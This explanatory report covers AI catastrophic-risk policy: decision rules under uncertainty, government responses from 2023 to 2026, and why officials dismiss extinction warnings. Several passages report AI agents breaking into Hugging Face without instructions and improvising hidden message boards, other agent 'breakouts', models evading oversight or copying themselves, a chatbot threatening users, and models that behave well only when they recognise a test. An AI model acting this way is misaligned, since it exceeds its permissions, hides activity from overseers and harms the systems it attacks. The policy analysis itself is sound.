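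*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, offers a way to report a disputed probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Somebody who insists on a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

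By the same logic, an expert who puts the probability of extinction at 25% might have firm evidence both for and against it. Or the expert could have almost no evidence, assigning 0.1% to the disaster happening, 0.3% to it not happening and 99.6% to ignorance, and get 25% by dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two. The $10 billion policy is worth $250 billion to the first expert. To the second, it is worth anywhere from $1 billion to $997 billion, if Belief and Plausibility serve as lower and upper limits. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts separately about the strength of the evidence for a disaster and the strength of the evidence against it. The answers would help ministers recognize when an estimate is mostly a guess, though they would not determine which policy to choose.

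### Turning stories into loss estimates

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many AI disasters cannot yet be given a probability at all, because nobody has imagined them. Their proposal borrows from terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one such exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions give the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers then work out what they would owe for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

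For AI, one team would write catastrophe scenarios in similar detail, covering what might cause each disaster and what might stop it. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results into a few summary figures. The first team would then use the underwriters' doubts to write new scenarios, so each round would add some disasters that no one had imagined before.

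The simplest mathematical model comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters by then and each Z is the cost of one disaster. If underwriters expected a certain kind of AI-driven blackout once in 50 years, at an average cost of $50 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. An estimate based only on past events would be zero until the first such blackout.

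Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to be independent, and research in psychology supports this. Adding detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable, so the people who write a scenario are the wrong people to judge its odds. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the method to calm some fears, because spelling out every step may reveal that one is very unlikely.

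The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks, however, because it has insurers estimate the losses from the bomb but not its likelihood. Underwriters could probably price an AI-driven blackout from the cost of earlier blackouts, but they would have to guess its frequency, much as the tournament's forecasters did. The method is even less useful for extinction, which would leave no insurers or claimants. It suits disasters of intermediate severity, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought more likely than not by 2050.

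### Deciding without a probability

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under *maximin*, a government compares the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. People often cite maximin in support of strict AI policy, but a government that applied it literally would reject the policy in the $10 billion example. That policy only makes the disaster less likely, so the worst case with it is the disaster plus the $10 billion cost. The government would favour only a measure that ruled the disaster out, and it would pay almost $10 trillion for that, however unlikely the disaster was.

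The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin only when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much. Independent audits of AI companies might meet the last condition. A worldwide halt to AI development is much harder to justify under that condition, because the people who disagree about AI also disagree about how much the world would lose by forgoing it.

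Sunstein is better known for attacking the strong form of the *precautionary principle*, which forbids an activity until somebody has shown it to be safe. He argues that it paralyses governments, because every option carries risks. Halting AI might leave diseases uncured or let a less careful country build the dangerous system first, so the principle forbids the halt as well. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. If this form were applied to AI, governments could not put off such measures merely because the danger is unproven, but they would still have to estimate its probability to decide whether a measure is cost-effective.

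Taleb and four co-authors proposed a narrower version of the strong precautionary principle in 2014. They reserve it for *ruin*, meaning harm that can spread everywhere and that nobody can undo. They exclude nuclear accidents, because the damage stays fairly local, but include genetically modified crops, a conclusion that many biologists reject. Their central argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are taken repeatedly. For example, if every new frontier model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, a hundred models would carry a chance of nearly 10%, although each release might look acceptable by itself. A loss of control over AI would meet their definition if it could happen, but people disagree about whether it could. The argument over crops suggests that adopting a rule for ruin will not settle that disagreement.

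That leaves policies that are worth having under most estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. Suppose the $10 billion is spent on computer security and also prevents $9 billion of ordinary cybercrime. Averting catastrophe then has to justify only the remaining $1 billion, so the policy breaks even at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, and even the superforecasters' median is high enough. Savings of that size are plausible, since cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Much of Kolt's preparedness programme would be justified on similar grounds, as would the compulsory incident reporting that Turner recommends.

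Turner also wants governments to license the largest training runs and slow them down. That would cost far more and bring fewer side benefits, so a government's view of it will still depend on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If the true risk is close to his estimate of one in three, a programme limited to measures that sceptics can accept would be badly inadequate.

Governments could postpone part of the argument over probability by agreeing in advance what would change their minds. Carpenter and colleagues cite AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky's "if-then" commitments, under which a developer shuts down a model if it shows a specified dangerous capability. A sceptic who thinks the capability will never appear gives up little by signing. The commitment needs a test that the model cannot pass by recognising it and behaving well, and someone with the authority to enforce the shutdown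 while competitors keep running their own models.

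## How have governments responded to the warnings since 2023?

Governments have signed several declarations on AI risk since 2023. None of the main ones gives a probability of catastrophe, so ministers could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was. They disagreed about what to do next, sometimes within a single cabinet, and they changed how they described the risk more readily than they changed their measures against it.

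### Partial acceptance in 2023 and 2024

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She asked for an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the UN's climate panel, but did not propose slowing AI development. She also praised the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

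Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was more guarded. In a speech in October 2023 he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and his government launched the AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after release. The institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

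At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. It states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the loss-of-control argument in diplomatic language. The declaration does not mention extinction, and it committed its signatories to little beyond sharing research and meeting again.

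The United States signed the summit's declaration, but Vice President Kamala Harris questioned how the word "existential" was being used. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an elderly man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. He had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies that July and September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

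Official acceptance of the risk probably peaked at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said severe risks could come from models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. Sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable.

China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. In September 2024, however, a government standards committee in Beijing published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that warns of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and "attempting to seize control from humans". The framework also lists the possibility that AI might become self-aware, although the usual argument for loss of control does not depend on this. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use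 nuclear weapons, but they announced no way of checking that either side was keeping its word.

### From safety to opportunity

American officials had begun to put more weight on competition before Donald Trump returned to office. On 14 January 2025, Vice President Harris recalled representing the United States at the Bletchley summit and setting out a vision of AI in the public interest (Harris, 2025, *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*). She said that to realise that vision, the country had to remain the global leader in AI and needed large data centres and the power to run them.

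Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office. Within the week, he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, according to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The stated purposes were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new US vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They called for AI to be safe and trustworthy but did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

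The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the text did too little to address national security. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government rejected the warnings of catastrophic risk. Brookings welcomed the summit's move away from existential risk because it considered other harms more urgent, but argued that governments would eventually have to deal with existential risk too.

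Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers kept the extreme risks in the institute's remit and dropped the more ordinary ones, so the change was less of a retreat from the fears of 2023 than the new name suggests. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it has since studied how AI agents misbehave in cyber tests.

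In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre nevertheless continued to test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. A month later Trump published his AI Action Plan. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". Because developers often cannot explain what their models do, the plan also recommended that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, but the fact sheet left out this recommendation.

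India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers were mainly concerned with which countries would get computing power, trained people and useful applications, and how much energy this would take. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, in which safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Catastrophic risk was now left to the expert report that accompanied the summit, part of a series that the Bletchley participants had commissioned. But Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, raised the question of control in his speech. He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to choose the direction.

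The declaration's softer wording brought the United States back as a signatory, alongside China. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### Screening models before release

On 2 June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told several departments to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government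 Preview of AI Models*.

Developers can choose whether to take part. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In their fact sheet, his officials contrasted this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". That description fits Biden's reporting requirement but not the voluntary commitments he obtained in 2023.

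The order treats a powerful model as a tool that a criminal or foreign state might use. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It has no instructions for cases in which agents break in without being asked, as happened at Hugging Face five weeks later. The screening might not have helped there either, because the government's 30-day period runs up to a planned release, and OpenAI had no plan to release the research model behind most of the attack.

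Even so, the US government had accepted that some models are dangerous enough for its intelligence service to examine before others get access to them. Trump signed the order three months before he called the fear of AI a hoax.

### Trump's September remarks

On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said he was concerned about failing to "win AI" and estimated that the US was about a year ahead of China.

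Three days later, after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump at his golf course in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He did not say which things, but also said in that answer that "we could put guardrails". When reporters asked later that day whether he was trying to minimise the risks, he said no and predicted that AI would do far more good than bad, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials responsible for cyber and science policy to meet that week to discuss next steps.

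On 14 September Trump dropped most of the qualifications. He wrote on his social network that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia (NDTV's *Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* quotes more of the post). He repeated the word that day in a phone call to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speaker at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that robots would not be taking over the world. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* reports that in other posts he described robots marching to "get rid of us all". It points out that this was hardly the most direct concern, since Amodei had warned about software agents seizing the internet.

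Trump conceded in the telephone call that "we have to be careful" and should "do things prudently", but said this was no reason to stop an industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Trump also claimed to have the danger under control. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He would have had no reason to boast of this if he believed that AI posed no danger. His position that week is easier to follow as two separate claims, that machines will not take over and that the president can deal with any company that misbehaves.

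The Pentagon's record is similarly mixed. One of its senior officials rejected Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" within days. But earlier in the year the department had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and the administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over limits the company had placed on military use of its models, so officials were worried about a supplier refusing orders rather than about losing control of an AI system.

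David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He admitted that he did not see what they saw in the laboratory. His position leaves the decision to slow down with companies that have said they find it hard to stop while their competitors continue.

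### Brussels and Beijing

Constantin also reports that the European Commission spent that week calling for global rules on AI, before Trump met Xi in Washington later in the month. The EU had not repeated the 2023 extinction warning in every document since, but it had kept the remedy that von der Leyen proposed alongside the warning. In November, EU leaders met in Dublin "with rogue agents on their minds" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

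Trump claimed on 14 September that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". A day earlier Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned in an article that AI endangered the country's national security. NDTV reports that he singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities, and feared that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. Chen was describing misuse by a rival, whereas the standards committee in 2024 had described AI itself seizing power. Both official Chinese positions express concern about AI. Xi's government also had its own rules for AI, so it could have refused to slow down and still regulated the technology.

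The United States and China reached a modest agreement when their presidents met, eleven days after the "hoax" posts. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, which would be valuable even to people who expect no AI takeover. The agreement does not oblige either country to slow AI development or let the other inspect its models.

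### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". On a single page, each company agrees to four layers of control:

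1. Internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

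*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the first layer, which is the most relevant to the argument about control. In it, the companies promised to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise only makes sense if a model can do something its developer did not intend. It also applies during training, so it covers internal models like the one at OpenAI, which the June order could miss. Trump signed this text about alignment two weeks after he called an AI takeover a hoax.

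A person can support the accord while thinking that talk of an AI takeover is absurd, because the accord deals with the security problem of models that break into computers. It also gives nobody the power to halt a training run. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing" and that Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

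The accord depends heavily on audits but gives little detail about them. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and left standards to future meetings among themselves. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and tests. Crowell & Moring add that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but set no date for doing so.

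On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. Under the order, the administration will no longer "acknowledge the usage" of the older term. He gave officials 60 days to draft a federal definition of the new one. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

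Nick Bostrom and the people he influenced use "superintelligence" for the machine they fear. Trump's order applies the term to the whole technology, including a chatbot that helps people find government services. Britain had replaced an alarming word with a more familiar one, but Trump uses the alarming word to promote AI, which could make American policy harder to interpret. An official who promises leadership in "super intelligence" may only mean better software, and in Washington a warning against building superintelligence now sounds like a warning against AI in general.

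### The task force and attacks by AI agents

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is its vice chair. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), its job includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" on AI.

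The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The council is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to the question Trump had dismissed as a hoax a month earlier. Sacks, who had questioned the laboratories' motives for asking to slow down, was a co-chair of the council in September. The report could still be rigorous, but readers will have reason to check whether the council examined the evidence from inside the laboratories that Sacks said he had not seen.

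The Justice Department announced its own task force, with a narrower purpose, on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes that purpose as protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers. These are all people or organisations, but when an AI agent acts without instructions, prosecutors have no defendant unless they charge the company that built or ran it.

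On 12 November, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-enabled attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. Constantin notes that OpenAI and other companies had disclosed a series of breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

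If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both reported to one office in July, somebody might have worked out sooner whose agents were behind the attack. But OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the June alarm, so a useful reporting standard would have to define which alarms count as incidents. IBTimes UK reports that the administration has not announced any mandatory reporting, and the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

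The administration may soon have to answer to a less friendly Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and the party's incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On 3 December members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor the alignment of its models. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have a board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent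 discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

These are the accord's first deadlines, and they will make it possible to check whether a company has kept at least part of its promise. It will be easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but harder to judge whether that auditor would have caught the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised. The companies have four weeks to find auditors who could.

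## Why do policymakers reject catastrophic framings?

Trump's accord with the AI companies seems inconsistent with his "hoax" posts, so officials' statements about catastrophe are not reliable evidence of what they believe. Officials who reject the warnings say that nobody has proved the danger, that rules would hurt the economy or let China pull ahead, or that existing laws are enough. These reasons are easy to document but may be excuses. Observers suggest other causes, such as lobbying and the electoral calendar, which few officials would admit to. Those causes may be closer to the truth, though most of the evidence for them is indirect.

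### What officials say in surveys

Policymakers may reject catastrophic framings less than the headlines suggest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The increase was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while the share among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

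Most respondents worried about fairly ordinary harms, though. They expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and more political polarisation (59%). When asked how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers, 24% said they did not know.

These officials run counties, towns and townships. Of them, 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications. People who feel unable to judge an argument have a reason to put off acting on it. But ignorance can make people credulous as well as dismissive, so it explains hesitation better than it explains rejection.

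State legislators have more power over AI companies. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices replied. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to do it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. Only about 2% of those invited responded, so the sample probably over-represents legislators who were already interested in AI, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

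The most recent poll is also small, covering 40 members of the Ohio legislature in March 2026 (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation. Republicans were split, with 40% favoring state regulation, 28% favoring federal regulation and 24% undecided. Only 8% of the Republicans, about two people, wanted no regulation.

Some legislators have gone further and accepted the catastrophic framing. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement calling superintelligence an extinction risk and asking for binding regulation, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Eleven MPs from three parties have co-sponsored an amendment that treats superintelligent AI as a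 possible national security threat. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, though private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Few legislators seem to oppose all AI regulation. The polls provide much less evidence about how many reject the warning of extinction, because most of their questions were about other things. The clearest rejections have come from people at the top of national governments, who do not take part in such polls.

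### The demand for proof

The most respectable reason officials give is a lack of evidence. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most severe risks from advanced models. He wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, had told him in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that such models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and argues against them.

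Days before the veto, seventeen researchers published an academic version of the governor's argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law against a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a chatbot gives a poisoner only what any search engine would have found, its marginal risk is close to zero, and a law aimed at the chatbot would do little to protect anyone.

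Officials who cite this argument tend to leave out the rest of it. Bommasani and colleagues also expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future. They asked for an early-warning system, more openness from developers, and an agreed plan matching possible discoveries about AI to policy responses, much like Karnofsky's "if-then" commitments.

Casper and colleagues reply that governments cannot count on evidence emerging on its own, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth flight in 1986, after engineers discounted warnings partly because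 the first nine flights had succeeded. If a government waits for evidence without requiring any, it depends on the goodwill of the companies it might regulate.

Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for proof with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This precedent shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but it is not evidence that Newsom or the seventeen researchers were doing so, even though five of the seventeen had company ties that their article did not list. Doctors in 1965 could also count sick smokers, whereas nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control. The ozone layer, which they also discuss, is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

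Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15, while the United States and Britain had each enacted one, a government institute that studies AI.

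The dispute is therefore mainly over whether the law should compel disclosure now, since both groups want more of it. The official advice to Newsom has since moved towards the critics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts prediction, modelling and simulation as evidence, along with observed harm. Under that definition, the fact that a harm has never happened is a weak reason to dismiss a warning, although an official can still object that the modelling is poor.

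A lack of proof is a fair reason to hesitate over a ban on training larger models, but not to refuse incident reporting. Critics also demand proof of harms that are not catastrophic. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Jacobson and colleagues recount that a critic in Idaho used almost the same words in 2019 against a bill on software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept the requirement to disclose how it works, and won a unanimous vote. Legislators apparently ask for less proof when the remedy is less burdensome.

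The attack on Hugging Face has supplied some of the missing evidence. It caused no mass casualties, so it does not meet the standard in the Lofgren letter, but AI agents that break into other companies are no longer hypothetical. More reporting will add cases, but no number of small incidents can prove that a future system would be uncontrollable, so officials who insist on that proof will not get it in time to use it.

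### Rivalry with China

The argument from competition is that any country that slows down gives the lead to another. This is the Trump administration's official position. The White House argues in its AI Action Plan that regulation would impede American dominance, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same case in *Is AI doomsday another bust*, writing about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. Hyden expects that Chinese developers would face no such limits and would easily overtake American ones.

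The argument that a pause would give China the lead is a serious objection to a pause in one country. It has little force against audits or incident reports, which would barely slow a company down. It also assumes that the winner could control the superintelligence it built. If the loss-of-control argument is right, the first country to build one gains nothing by it, and a rival's recklessness becomes a reason to negotiate. People who reject the loss-of-control argument will see only the lost lead. The China argument therefore rarely persuades anyone who was worried to begin with and works best on people who already doubt the danger.

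There is good evidence that national leaders mean what they say about competition with China, since Kamala Harris also spoke of American leadership shortly before Trump returned to office. The evidence that this concern influences other politicians is weaker. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics. The two kinds did equally well at getting recipients to click on links or sign up for an online seminar. Clicks and sign-ups are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and state legislators do not make foreign policy. Still, if fear of China dominated their thinking about AI, the competition emails should have done better.

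Voters do not seem to be pushing politicians to race, either. A Fox News poll found that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development, while two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

### Economic stakes and lobbying

Officials openly cite the economic cost of regulation, and Hyden calls the Sanders bill a "death knell" for an industry that could discover new medicines. A ban would have a real economic cost, though its size depends on what AI would otherwise have achieved. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* finds that states make less AI policy when unemployment and inflation are rising. This could mean that lawmakers avoid burdening business in hard times or, equally, that they are busy with other problems.

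Observers infer that lobbying is one reason policymakers reject catastrophic framings. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI, and Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. They also studied two bills in Colorado. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for drastic changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses spoke against it, and it won some Republican votes.

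Who attends a hearing may well affect how legislators vote, but two bills in one state are too few to establish this, and neither bill was about catastrophe. A simple lobbying explanation is also harder to defend in 2026 because, as Hyden acknowledges, some of the industry's leaders are asking for regulation. AI companies therefore disagree, and officials could not simply do what all of them wanted. Whether the companies that issue warnings have selfish reasons for doing so is a separate dispute.

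### Are existing laws enough?

On 19 September 2026 Trump wrote that his government would be "looking for BAD" in the AI industry and could deal with it through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Michael Lind quotes the post with approval in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). He argues that no single law could sensibly cover AI because it is a tool with many uses, each in a sector that already has its own rules. He cites Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

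Khan's post does not support rejecting the warnings, because someone can take the danger seriously and still want prosecutors to start with the powers they have. She added that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts as well as enforce old laws, and she once put her own p(doom) at 15%.

Relying on existing law is risky because most of it takes effect only after harm is done. A court can make a company pay for a hacked server, and the prospect of paying may make the company more careful. But no damages award could compensate for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and a company that expects to go bankrupt long before it has paid in full has too little reason to prevent one. For the same reason, governments inspect nuclear power stations instead of relying on lawsuits after an accident.

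### Failed prophecies and "technopanic"

Hyden himself doubts the AI warnings because earlier doomsday predictions failed, such as the one, supposedly based on the Mayan calendar, that the world would end in December 2012. Trump's "hoax" is a similar reply.

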